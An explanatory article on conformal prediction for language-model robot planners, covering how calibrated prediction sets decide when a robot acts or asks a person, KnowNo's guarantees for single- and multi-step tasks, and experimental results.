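# Conformal prediction for language-model and robot planners that decide when to ask for help

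## What does conformal prediction add to a language model's confidence?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error rate to a model's guesses. It returns a set of answers rather than one, sized so that the set includes the correct answer at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as nine times in ten. Statisticians developed the method in the late 1990s for classification and regression. Since 2023, roboticists have applied it to robots that use a language model to plan their actions. The robot can go ahead when the set contains a single action, and ask a person which one they meant when it contains several.

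### How a planner goes wrong

The planner of such a robot is a language model, together with its prompts, that proposes the next action based on a text description of the scene and an instruction in everyday words. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The kitchen, the instruction and the goal the person has in mind make up one scenario. The planner has to infer the goal from the instruction and the description of the kitchen.

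Both bowls fit the sentence here, and skill with language does not reveal which one the person wants, though a good model may well predict that metal does not belong in a microwave. But not all loose wording calls for a question. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robots that act, ask or decline, counts a kitchen instruction as ambiguous only if its vague phrase matches two or more objects in view, those objects lead to different actions, and a sensible assistant would ask. The last condition removed 55 pairs of tasks that involved choosing between interchangeable plates, pans or tools. Its author, answering the vague versions of these tasks blind, would have carried out 45, asked about 9 and declined 1. *CIRRA* (2026), a planner for household robots, uses a more mechanical test. Its robot asks when an action in the instruction does not map onto exactly one of its skills, or when a location is missing.

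The other source of error is the model itself. Ren and colleagues describe planners that refer to objects absent from the scene or call movement commands the robot may not have. An ambiguous instruction should at least spread the model's probability over several options, but when the model is confidently wrong, its probabilities look the same as when it is right.

### Why the model's own numbers will not do

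Setting a threshold requires a confidence score for each possible action. One way to get these scores is to turn planning into a multiple-choice question. The model writes a short list of candidate actions, labelled A, B, C and so on, and is then given that list and asked to choose a letter. Each action's score is the probability the model gives its letter, rescaled so that the scores sum to one. Scoring the letters instead of the full text avoids a bias against long descriptions. The probability of a sentence is the product of a probability for each word, so it tends to shrink as the sentence grows, and a long description of the right action can score lower than a short description of the wrong one.

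A language model is calibrated if answers it gives a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and likewise for other scores. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out, neither pre-training on the next token nor tuning on human preferences requires the probability of an answer to match its frequency of being right. However, pre-training penalises the model by a rule under which true probabilities score best, and Ren and colleagues suggest that large models may come near them for this reason. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, checked the match on exam questions with LLaMA-13B, an open model of that year. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was modest, from 1% in high-school biology to 7% in marketing, but the gap at particular confidence levels was considerable in most subjects.

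Later kinds of training may well have made calibration worse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often degrades calibration when it rewards only right answers, and so never penalises a guess, but that adding a reward for calibration improves it. Models that reason before they answer have a further problem. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), the final answer token had a probability close to 1 after nearly every chain of reasoning. When the researchers swapped in reasoning for the opposite answer, the model switched to that answer, again with a probability close to 1. They argue that the last token merely extracts a conclusion the text has already reached, so its probability is a poor measure of doubt.

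Asking the model to state its chances in words does not obviously help:

- *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) put 1,140 Python tasks to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and every one overestimated its success rate.
- *Blind Spots* (2026) found gaps of 13 to 41 percentage points between predicted and actual success on command-line tasks.
- *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found overestimates, before and after the work, for coding agents that in fact succeeded 22% to 35% of the time.

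These forecasts are for whole tasks, so the sizes of the gaps may not hold for a planner's confidence in its lettered options. The gaps are still a reason not to trust a model's confidence without checking it.

### The procedure

Conformal prediction leaves the model and its numbers as they are. It measures, on cases with known answers, how low the confidence in the correct option tends to fall. The version that suits planners is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out in a few steps. For a planner they come to this:

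1. Collect N scenarios from the same source as those the robot will meet, run the planner on each, and have a person mark the correct option. This is the calibration set. It has to be fresh: the model has not trained on it, and nobody has tuned the prompts on it.
2. For each of these scenarios compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the planner gave the right answer little weight.
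3. Choose an error level ε, the share of cases in which the user accepts that the correct option is missed. Sort the N scores from the smallest up and take the one in position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call its value q.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option for which 1 minus its confidence is at most q. In other words, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. The options that remain are the prediction set.

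Suppose there are 19 calibration scenarios and ε is 0.1. The sorted scores, invented for the purpose, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.91. Since (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.72, and an option stays if its confidence is at least 0.28. Now the robot hears the instruction about the bowl, and the planner produces these options:

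| Option | Confidence | 1 − confidence | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.49 | 0.51 | yes |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.33 | 0.67 | yes |
| C. Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.09 | 0.91 | no |
| D. Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.04 | 0.96 | no |

Two options remain in the set, so the planner has a reason to ask for help. If the planner had given A a confidence of 0.81, no other option could have reached the 0.28 threshold, and the set would have contained only A. If it had given each of the five options a confidence of 0.2, none would have reached the threshold, and the set would have been empty.

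The correct option scored at or above the 0.28 cut-off in 18 of the 19 calibration scenarios. The cut-off is specific to this planner's scale, so its low value does not make it lax, and it does not mean that an option scoring 0.28 has a 28% chance of being right.

The extra 1 in N+1 counts the new case, and it matters when calibration data are scarce. With eight scenarios and ε = 0.1, the formula calls for the ninth score in a list of eight. That score doesn't exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and every option stays. The method needs at least nine scenarios to exclude any option at ε = 0.1, and at least 99 at ε = 0.01.

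### Why the correct option is usually inside

The proof compares the nonconformity score of the new scenario's correct option, as if that option were known, with the 19 calibration scores. The correct option is in the prediction set exactly when its score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score. If all 20 scenarios come from one source in no particular order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, counting from the smallest. The probability that it ranks 18th or lower, and so that the correct option is in the set, is 18/20, or 0.9.

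For any N large enough to give a finite threshold, the same count gives a probability of ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/(N+1) that the correct option is in the set. This is at least 1 − ε and exceeds it by at most 1/(N+1). The calculation assumes that no two scores are equal, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that ties can only raise the probability.

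The only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases, including the new one, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, as when someone shuffles twenty household tasks, calibrates on nineteen and tests on the last. Those draws are not independent, since each one removes a task from the pool, so exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent sampling from a single distribution. It can fail if the calibration set is not fresh. If an engineer had adjusted the prompt until the planner did well on the nineteen known scenarios, their scores would tend to be lower than the new one's, and the new score would no longer be equally likely to take each of the twenty places in the ranking.

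Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct option. The proof guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all the scenarios the robot might meet and all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. It does not guarantee conditional coverage, such as a rate of 90% within each kind of instruction.

The 90% describes the procedure, not any single set it produces. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain this with bets under the heading "Confidence says less than probability." Before anyone has looked at the data, one can safely offer odds of 9 to 1 that the set will contain the correct option, but after seeing the data one may want to withdraw the offer. A procedure that is right 90% of the time can still produce a set that contains every possible answer, which is certain to be right, or an empty set,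 which is certain to be wrong.

### What a bad model costs

The proof does not depend on how good the planner is. If the planner's confidence scores were replaced with random noise, the new score would still be equally likely to take any of the twenty places. The prediction set would then be a random selection of options, large enough to contain the correct one at the promised rate but otherwise useless. Angelopoulos and Bates use this case to show that the quality of the model affects the size of the sets.

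This concern is less hypothetical with reasoning models. Suppose a planner always gives its top option a confidence of 0.999 and is wrong in two scenarios out of ten. In a fifth of the calibration scenarios, the correct option then has a confidence of no more than 0.001. To reach 90% coverage, the cut-off has to drop to that level or below, and the prediction set can fill up with options to which the planner gave almost no confidence. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the robot may ask the person for help almost every time.

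Ren and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they swapped language models in their planner. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was biased toward the letters D and E and against A and B. With the target at 85%, plans succeeded in 87% of cases with both GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2L. But a person had to help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

### Where the method comes from

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, published with Gammerman in 2005. The original method refits the model for every possible answer to every new case, which is infeasible for a large language model. The split version, which Vovk and Gammerman's circle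 developed with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou in 2002, fits the model once and then needs only the model's scores.

Kumar and colleagues were among the first to try conformal prediction on a language model. They used four-option multiple-choice exam questions from 16 subjects in the MMLU collection. For each subject, they calibrated on half the questions and tested on the other half, over 100 random splits. At a target of 90%, coverage held in every subject. The prediction sets were larger in formal logic and college chemistry, where the model did poorly, than in marketing. When they calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics, so that the cases were no longer exchangeable, coverage fell to about 83%.

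*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) later used the set to shorten the question as well, removing the answers outside it and asking the model again. Exam questions come with four answers, one of them correct. Ren and colleagues built their system, KnowNo, for robot planners, which have to write the list of possible answers themselves.

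## How does a robot use prediction sets to decide when to ask?

KnowNo starts with a language model, which turns an instruction into a list of possible next actions. A calibrated threshold then removes the unlikely ones. If exactly one action is left, the robot goes ahead with it. Otherwise, it asks a person for help. A separate controller turns the chosen action into arm movements. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a simulated arm and on several real robots. In most of their experiments, the robot plans once for each instruction. Tasks with several decisions in a row need a different calibration.

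### Writing the options

The first prompt describes the robot's surroundings. In the kitchen experiments, it mentions a counter with two closed drawers (top and middle) and bins for landfill, recycling and compost. It then gives a few worked examples from other scenes, each with an instruction and a list of possible actions, followed by the objects now on the counter and the new instruction. In one published example, the objects are a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi, and the person says, "Put the Coke in the drawer please." The model wrote four options: pick up the Coke, put it in the top drawer, put it in the bottom drawer, or pick up the Pepsi.

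The prompt had not mentioned a bottom drawer. If the person meant the middle one, then strictly speaking the right action is not on the list, and applying a threshold can't add it. To allow for this, KnowNo's program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", after the model has written its four. The program then shuffles all five so that a bias toward certain letters, like GPT-3.5's, doesn't always favor the same option, such as the one added last.

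A second prompt repeats the scene and instruction and adds the five lettered options. The model's next-token probabilities for the letters are the confidence scores.

KnowNo has the model list possible actions and then scores the letter that labels each one, instead of scoring whole sentences. One reason is the bias against long sentences, and another is that the same action can be worded in many ways. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it" describe the same action, but a model splits its probability between them, so its scores can suggest uncertainty about what to do when there is none. Earlier researchers dealt with this by sampling many sentences and grouping them by meaning, which takes a lot of computation. KnowNo prompts the model for a few options that differ in meaning, and then needs only one more query to score them.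 In simulation, scoring whole sentences instead of letters made the robot ask for help more often.

### Acting, asking and stopping

For each experiment, Ren and colleagues drew 400 calibration scenarios and labelled the correct option in each, which took about an hour and a half when each scenario had one decision. Calibration produces a single cut-off that the robot applies to every later instruction.

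The conference version of the paper shows the decision for "place the bowl in the microwave" with a plastic and a metal bowl on the counter. The numbers are illustrative:

- 0.44 for putting the plastic bowl in the microwave
- 0.41 for putting the metal bowl in the microwave
- 0.08 for putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin
- 0.03 for putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin

The remaining 0.04 would belong to the option "not listed here". With a cut-off of 0.21, only the first two options stay in the prediction set. The model turns these into a question, "Which one, plastic or metal?" The person answers the plastic one, and the robot puts that bowl in the microwave.

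The robot decides whether to ask only by counting the options that pass the cut-off. It does not separately judge whether the instruction is ambiguous. Because the five scores sum to one, at most four options can pass a cut-off of 0.21, and at most one can pass a cut-off above 0.5.

The rule is to act if the set contains exactly one option and to turn to the person otherwise. Assuming the person wants the plastic bowl in the microwave, these are the possible courses of events:

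| Options in the prediction set | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | The robot acts | Right |
| Plastic bowl or metal bowl in the microwave | The robot asks, and the person picks the plastic bowl | Right |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | The robot acts | Wrong |
| Metal bowl in the microwave, or plastic bowl in the recycling bin | The robot asks, and the person finds no right option and halts it | Not done |
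| None | The robot turns to the person, who halts it | Not done |

The fifth option, "an option not listed here", is the correct answer to the multiple-choice question when the right action is missing from the model's list. If the prediction set includes this option, the person tells the robot what to do and the robot does it. A set containing only this option is technically a singleton, but it has no action to carry out, so the sensible reading is that the robot asks in this case too.

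### From coverage to completed tasks

In the table, the task fails only in rows where the correct option is missing from the set. Ren and colleagues base their first theorem, Proposition 1, on this observation. It applies to a robot that makes one decision per scenario, calibrates for coverage of 1 − ε, and asks for help whenever the set does not contain exactly one option. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks from the same source.

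The proof needs only a few lines. Suppose the correct option is in the set. Either it is alone there, and the robot carries it out, or it has company, and the person picks it. The task succeeds in both cases, so a failure requires that the correct option is missing:

P(task fails) ≤ P(correct option is not in the set) ≤ ε

The first inequality depends on the person recognising the correct option and choosing it truthfully, and on the controller carrying out the chosen action. Ren and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it assumes successful execution and a correct description of the objects in the text given to the model. If the camera software labels a plastic bowl as metal, the planner can choose the right option and the robot can still put the wrong object in the microwave.

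The proposition includes δ because a robot's maker would normally calibrate once and then use the same cut-off for a long time. Marginal coverage doesn't protect against an unlucky draw of calibration scenarios, which gives a cut-off that is too strict and drops the right option too often. Ren and colleagues limit the chance of such a draw to 1% by setting δ to 0.01, which requires calibrating for higher coverage than their target. By their formula, a target of 85% with 400 scenarios means calibrating for about 89%.

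### Why one cut-off for all instructions

Proposition 1 also covers how much the robot asks. If the model's confidence scores were the true probabilities, no other way of forming sets could achieve the same completion rate with smaller sets on average.

A single probability cut-off for all scenarios reaches 85% overall coverage with the fewest options in the prediction sets. Each option included adds one to the total size of the sets and raises coverage in proportion to its probability of being correct. The total is therefore smallest when the most probable options are included first, whichever scenario they come from, until coverage reaches 85%, which amounts to keeping every option above the cut-off.

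The more obvious method is to add up the model's scores within each scenario, starting from the highest, until they exceed 85%. Suppose the scores are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The top option falls short of 85%, so the second is added, and the robot asks a question even though it has a clear favourite. With KnowNo and a cut-off of 0.21, the robot would act on the favourite. If the scores are right, it would be wrong in one out of five such scenarios, which is worse than the target. Scenarios where the planner is more confident or the person helps would have to make up for this. The single cut-off is therefore efficient because it lets the error rate differ between scenarios.

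The second part of the proposition is weaker than the first. It requires true probabilities, which language models do not reliably produce, while the completion rate holds for any scores. It also concerns the size of the sets, not how often the robot asks for help, and the robot interrupts a person once whether two options remain or four. Ren and colleagues mention maximising the number of sets with only one option as future work.

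### The methods it had to beat

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five simpler ways of deciding when to ask:

- Simple Set is the adding-up method just described, applied to the same letter probabilities as KnowNo.
- Ensemble Set also adds up scores, but it gets them by putting the multiple-choice question to the model 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt. An option's score is the share of runs in which the model picks it.
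- Prompt Set has the model write out the set itself, after a few examples of how to do so.
- Binary has the model write one action and then label itself "Certain" or "Uncertain". The robot asks when the label is "Uncertain", but has no list of options to offer.
- No Help always carries out the option with the highest score.

Simple Set and Ensemble Set let the user choose a target error level, but they don't guarantee that the actual error rate will match it. If the model is overconfident, the right option may be missing from the set far more often than the target allows. Prompt Set and Binary have no such setting, so a user who wants fewer errors would have to rewrite the prompt, with no guarantee that this would help.

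The last two methods may have performed poorly because nobody had trained the model for them. Ren and colleagues concede that fine-tuning might help, but when they tried it with OpenAI's GPT-3, the model overfitted their data even with thousands of examples. That result is little evidence of how well a current model would do if asked directly whether it is certain.

### Blocks and bowls in simulation

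The simulated robot arm faced three blocks and three bowls, in green, yellow and blue, and had to move some of them to a given place. The researchers started from a precise goal and made the instruction vague in one of three ways. In the attribute setting, they used looser names, such as "receptacle" for a bowl or "navy" for blue. In the numeric setting, they wrote "a few" or "some" for two or three objects. In the spatial setting, they wrote "next to" or "near" when the person wanted the object on a particular side. They set ε to 0.15 and ran 200 trials for each method in each setting.

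Overall, KnowNo came closest to the target success rate of 85%. Simple Set and Ensemble Set did not reach it consistently, and the three methods without an adjustable setting were further off. The gaps grew as the instructions became more ambiguous, and in the spatial setting Prompt Set completed only 35% of the tasks. With 200 trials, a method with a true success rate of 85% can easily score five points higher or lower by chance, but a result of 35% is much too low to be explained this way.

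KnowNo asked for help in 18% of the attribute tasks, 69% of the spatial ones and 79% of the numeric ones. Ren and colleagues rank the spatial instructions as the most ambiguous, since "next to" can mean any of four sides, yet the robot asked more often on the numeric tasks. These results are compatible because the robot needs to ask whenever an instruction has more than one plausible reading, whether it has two or four. The average prediction set was also about the same size in the spatial and numeric settings, at a little over two options.

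A comparison at a single error level favours whichever method happens to suit that level. The researchers therefore varied ε, from 0.25 down to 0.01 for KnowNo and from 0.6 down to 0.01 for the two adding-up methods, and compared how much help each method needed to reach the same success rate. KnowNo needed less than Simple Set, and the difference was larger in the more ambiguous settings, reaching 24% at certain success levels. This figure is probably in percentage points, since the paper also describes a drop from 0.81 to 0.67 as 14%. It is best read as a maximum, since the introduction of the conference version gives the saving over the baselines as 10–15%.

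Among the other methods, Binary did well at some success levels, and Ensemble Set reached high success with little help when the user could tolerate a fair number of errors. But Ensemble Set takes 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios the model never chose the right option in its 20 runs. That option then had a score of zero, and setting a higher coverage target did not add it to the prediction set.

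This design allows a robot to ask for help nearly every time, and in another experiment one did. The researchers gave a two-armed robot only ambiguous instructions, such as a request for a mango from someone who hadn't said which side of the table they were on. At ε = 0.15, the plans succeeded in 84% of cases with a help rate of 92%. In ten trials, the real robot asked for help nine times and succeeded nine times.

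### The office kitchen

The kitchen experiment used a mobile robot in front of a counter with three objects on it. Some instructions had one right answer, such as "Bring me a Coke", and others had several, such as "Bring me something with a kick", which either Red Bull or jalapeño chips would satisfy. Others didn't specify which drawer the person meant, required working out what "it" referred to, or carried a risk, as with the bowl and the microwave. When several options were acceptable, the calibration used the one with the highest confidence, so that the set would contain at least one acceptable option at the guaranteed rate.

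The results below use PaLM-2L as the language model. Plan success means the planner arrived at an acceptable action, with any help it got. Task success means the robot also carried out that action.

| Method | Coverage setting | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
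| No Help | none | 0.62 | 0.51 | none | 0 |

The first two methods have equal plan success because the researchers adjusted Simple Set in simulation until it matched KnowNo, so that the help rates could be compared. KnowNo did as well with 14 fewer questions per 100 tasks. Simple Set succeeded 87% of the time at a nominal setting of 76%, so a user who wanted 85% success and set it to 85% would have been asked more questions than necessary.

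Task success was about 11 points lower than plan success in every row, because the robot's movements worked only about 86% of the time. Proposition 1 assumes that they always work, and KnowNo completed only 76% of tasks when it was set for 85%.

If the three methods faced comparable tasks, help raised plan success by 25 tasks in every 100 compared with the row without help, and KnowNo asked in 67. In most of the other 42 tasks where it asked, the person must have confirmed the option the planner had already ranked first. In some, the right option was missing, so the answer could not save the task. A user may find that a lot of questions for the improvement. The robot could not tell beforehand which questions would matter, though a planner with sharper scores would have needed to ask fewer.

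The guarantee does not cover how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking, which a user would also want to know. KnowNo's plans succeeded in 87% of tasks and failed in 13%, and it acted alone in 33%. The share of its unassisted actions that were wrong could have been anywhere from zero, if every failure ended with a person halting the robot, to about four in ten, if every failure occurred when it acted alone.

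Ren and colleagues also published a random sample of seven kitchen scenarios in which KnowNo acted correctly on its own while Simple Set asked for help. In four, more than one object would have satisfied the person, so there was little need to ask. For example, when told to bring something to drink, KnowNo kept only the bottled tea, while Simple Set also kept "an option not listed here" and so asked unnecessarily.

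In another case from the sample, KnowNo should have asked for help but didn't. The counter held a Coke, a Sprite and a bag of chips, and the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer." KnowNo's set contained only one option, to put the Coke in the top drawer. This was what the person wanted, but the instruction didn't specify which soda or which drawer. The researchers attribute the confident choice to the model's bias toward top drawers. Simple Set kept three options and asked, as a careful human assistant probably would have. KnowNo's lower help rate is therefore partly the result of skipping questions it should have asked and happening to guess right. The error budget permits this, because the user has accepted failure in 15% of cases, and those can include a person who wants the middle drawer.

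### What later systems have kept

PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5 have both been superseded, though the design has lasted. The guarantee carries over to a new model once someone calibrates that model, but the help rates and the 62% success rate without help do not.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) keeps KnowNo's multiple-choice question, its calibrated cut-off and its rule that the robot acts only when one option remains in the set. A person still halts the robot if the right action is not in the set. The model no longer writes the options, which come from a fixed list of all valid pairings of a skill with an object, such as picking up a key. *CoFineLLM* also fine-tunes the model to leave fewer options in the set. Training penalises the model when a wrong action passes the cut-off along with the right one. When the right action is missing, training does not penalise extra options and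 instead prioritises getting the answer right.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can execute whatever the planner chooses. A trained control policy proposes several movements, and a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then describes each predicted outcome in words, for example that the robot inserts the block into the back right hole. These descriptions become the lettered options, with "none of the above" at the end, and the cut-off works as before.

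In KnowNo, the last option, "an option not listed here", indicates that the planner did not generate the right action. In Yuan and colleagues' system, a set containing only "none of the above" indicates that the robot lacks the skill, since none of the movements it can generate would do the job. Rephrasing the instruction would not help, so the robot asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. When several options remain, it asks what the person meant. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over earlier methods that choose among proposed movements without calibration.

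KnowNo has also become a standard point of comparison. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks for testing such systems, compares it with Binary, No Help and two other methods, with a target success rate of 80%. *AmbiK* counts a request for help only when the set has more than one option, while KnowNo's rule also has the robot ask when the set is empty. The two help rates can therefore differ if a planner often scores every option below the cut-off.

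*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (October 2026) starts its review of ambiguous instructions with KnowNo. It criticizes KnowNo for assuming the user will answer correctly and so doing nothing to make its questions easy to answer.

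## How can the guarantee cover a task of many steps?

Proposition 1 covers a robot that makes one decision per instruction. Most chores take several decisions, and the planner often has to see the result of one action before it can choose the next. For these tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks instead of single decisions. This guarantees that, with the person's help, the robot gets every step right in at least a fraction 1 − ε of tasks.

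### Why calibrating each step is not enough

Suppose a task has five steps, and the prediction set at each step contains the correct option with probability 95%. If the misses are independent, all five sets contain the correct option with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Without assuming independence, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the five 5% chances, or 25%, so at least 75% of tasks have no miss. This is called the union bound. The figure could be as high as 95%, but only if all the misses fell on the same tasks.

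To guarantee 95% coverage over five steps, a designer could require 99% coverage at each step. But this requires at least 99 calibration tasks and sets the cut-offs for the worst case, in which no two misses fall on the same task. Ren and colleagues describe similar problems in earlier conformal methods for robot motion. Some were too cautious because they relied on the union bound, some guaranteed safety only on average over the steps, and others needed extra calibration data.

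The 95% itself is also hard to be sure of, because the steps of a task depend on each other. Each action changes what the robot sees next, so 400 tasks of three steps each give an engineer 400 independent cases, not 1,200. If a robot puts an egg on the wrong plate, its next prompt describes a situation that never occurs in a calibration set where every earlier action was correct.

### One score per task

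In the multi-step version of KnowNo, each calibration case is a whole task. It consists of the prompts the planner would receive if every earlier action had been correct, together with the correct option at each step. The task's score is the planner's lowest confidence in the correct option at any step. The usual calibration procedure then turns these scores into one cut-off, which the robot applies at every step of a new task.

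Here is an invented example with seven calibration tasks of three steps each. The table gives the confidence in the correct option:

| Task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
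| 7 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

With ε = 0.25, the rule uses the sixth-lowest nonconformity score, since (7+1) × 0.75 = 6. This corresponds to the second-lowest confidence in a column. Calibrating each step separately gives cut-offs of 0.71, 0.46 and 0.74. Each keeps the correct option in six of the seven tasks, but the misses fall on different tasks, so only four tasks keep the correct option at all three steps. Calibrating on the last column gives a single cut-off of 0.38, which keeps the correct option at all three steps in six of the seven tasks.

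Suppose the planner scores its two best options 0.55 and 0.40 at the second step of a new task. With the separate cut-off of 0.46, the robot would act on the first option. With the cut-off of 0.38, both options would stay in the set, so the robot would ask for help.

### Why the guarantee holds

Calibration uses complete tasks, but a robot in the middle of a task cannot know what its later prompts will be. The minimum gets around this because the lowest of several numbers is above a cut-off exactly when all of them are:

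lowest confidence over the steps ≥ 1 − q  ⟺  confidence ≥ 1 − q at every step

Conformal prediction on whole tasks produces the set of plans whose lowest per-step confidence reaches the cut-off. A plan meets this condition exactly when its confidence reaches the cut-off at every step, so picking one option from the prediction set at each step gives the same plans. The robot can therefore build the set as it goes, using only what it has seen so far, and the set contains the correct plan with probability at least 1 − ε.

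This probability applies to a run in which every earlier action was correct, but a real robot makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues handle this one step at a time. If the set contains the correct option, the robot takes it, with or without the person's help, as in a one-step task. The next prompt is then the same as it would be after only correct actions, so the run still resembles the calibration tasks. If the set doesn't contain the correct option, the task has failed.

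The real run therefore matches the all-correct run up to the first miss. Later steps may look nothing like the calibration data, but they cannot affect the bound because the task already counts as a failure. The steps may depend on each other in any way, and there is no need to divide ε among them. The final statement, Proposition 2, holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, as Proposition 1 does.

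The proof does not limit the damage after a miss. If the only option in the set is wrong, the robot acts on it and continues with a cut-off that is no longer guaranteed. A task that goes wrong only at the last step and one that goes wrong throughout each count as one failure, so the failure rate does not measure harm that builds up over an episode.

### What longer tasks cost

Longer tasks tend to lower the cut-off, because the lowest of ten scores tends to be lower than the lowest of three. More options then stay in the sets, and the robot asks for help more often. If misses were independent and equally likely at each step, completing 75% of tasks would require coverage of about 91% at each step of a three-step task, 97% for ten steps and 99% for thirty. Wang and colleagues fine-tune the planner in *CoFineLLM* because sets are large at high confidence levels.

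A single difficult step can also determine a task's score. In the example, the planner was confident at two of the three steps of task 5, but the first step brought the task's score down to 0.38. The low cut-off then applies to easy steps too, where it may keep options that a separate cut-off for those steps would have removed.

When the calibration tasks differ in length, the guarantee holds on average across the mix of lengths. A long task has more steps at which it can fall below the shared cut-off, so long tasks will probably fail at a rate above ε and short ones at a rate below it.

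Proposition 2 also repeats the claim that the sets are as small as possible if the model's scores are true probabilities. This claim is weaker than it was for a single step, because the score of a plan is now the minimum of its step scores. Suppose there are two steps with two equally likely options each. Each of the four plans has a probability of 0.25 but a minimum step score of 0.5. These four minimums add up to 2, so they are not probabilities, even though the step scores are. The product of the step scores would be a probability, but the robot could not use it to decide at the first step which options to keep, because whether a plan passes a cut-off on the product depends on all its steps.

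### When several actions are acceptable

A robot told to pick up three blocks can start with any of them. Each choice determines which actions are acceptable next, so the acceptable actions form a tree. For example, after picking up the blue block, the robot has to choose between the yellow and the green one. Labelling each step separately would lose this dependence on earlier choices.

Ren and colleagues reduce the tree to one branch. At each step, they consider the actions that are acceptable after those already chosen and take the one in which the planner has the most confidence. They use this branch as the correct plan for calibration. A set formed by a cut-off on confidence contains an acceptable action exactly when it contains the acceptable action with the highest confidence, so at any single step it is enough to check for that action.

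However, the person now has to follow the branch too. When the set contains several acceptable actions, the proof requires the person to choose the one the planner ranks highest. Ren and colleagues present the options in ranked order and ask the person for the first acceptable one. If both a blue and a yellow block are acceptable and the planner ranks the blue one higher, answering "yellow" takes the task off the branch. The planner may be less confident from there on, and the calibration data cannot rule this out. In a one-step task, any acceptable answer would do, since there are no later steps to affect.

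The choice of branch also depends on the model's confidence, so a team that switches to another model may need new labels for its calibration tasks as well as new scores.

### Sorting food

The multi-step experiment used a robot arm and 28 toy food items. Each task began with three items on a table, and the robot had to put the ones a simulated person liked on a blue plate and the others on a green plate. The person mostly preferred healthy food, but the prompt revealed only ten preferences, such as liking corn and disliking pretzels, so the planner had to guess the rest or ask. Labelling 400 calibration examples took about four hours.

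Ren and colleagues set ε to 0.25 and compared KnowNo with Simple Set, the adding-up method. As in the kitchen experiment, they first adjusted Simple Set in simulation so that its plan success rate matched KnowNo's, then ran 50 trials of each on the real robot.

| | KnowNo | Simple Set | No Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage setting | 75% | 58% | none |
| Plan success | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Task success | 74% | 72% | 38% |
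| Steps with a question | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Tasks with a question | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Average set size | 1.72 | 2.04 | none |

The results without help show how errors accumulate. A planner that gets about three out of four steps right will complete about 41% of three-step tasks if its errors are independent.

KnowNo's plans succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, almost exactly the target, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 63% to 86%. KnowNo asked fewer questions than Simple Set, though the difference is clearer per step than per task. Over the three steps of each task, KnowNo asked about 1.7 questions on average and Simple Set about 2.2. But KnowNo finished only four of the 50 tasks without asking anything, and Simple Set finished none, so a person who hopes to leave the room while the robot sorts the food would hardly notice the difference. If the researchers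 had set Simple Set's target to 75%, it would have asked at 87% of steps.

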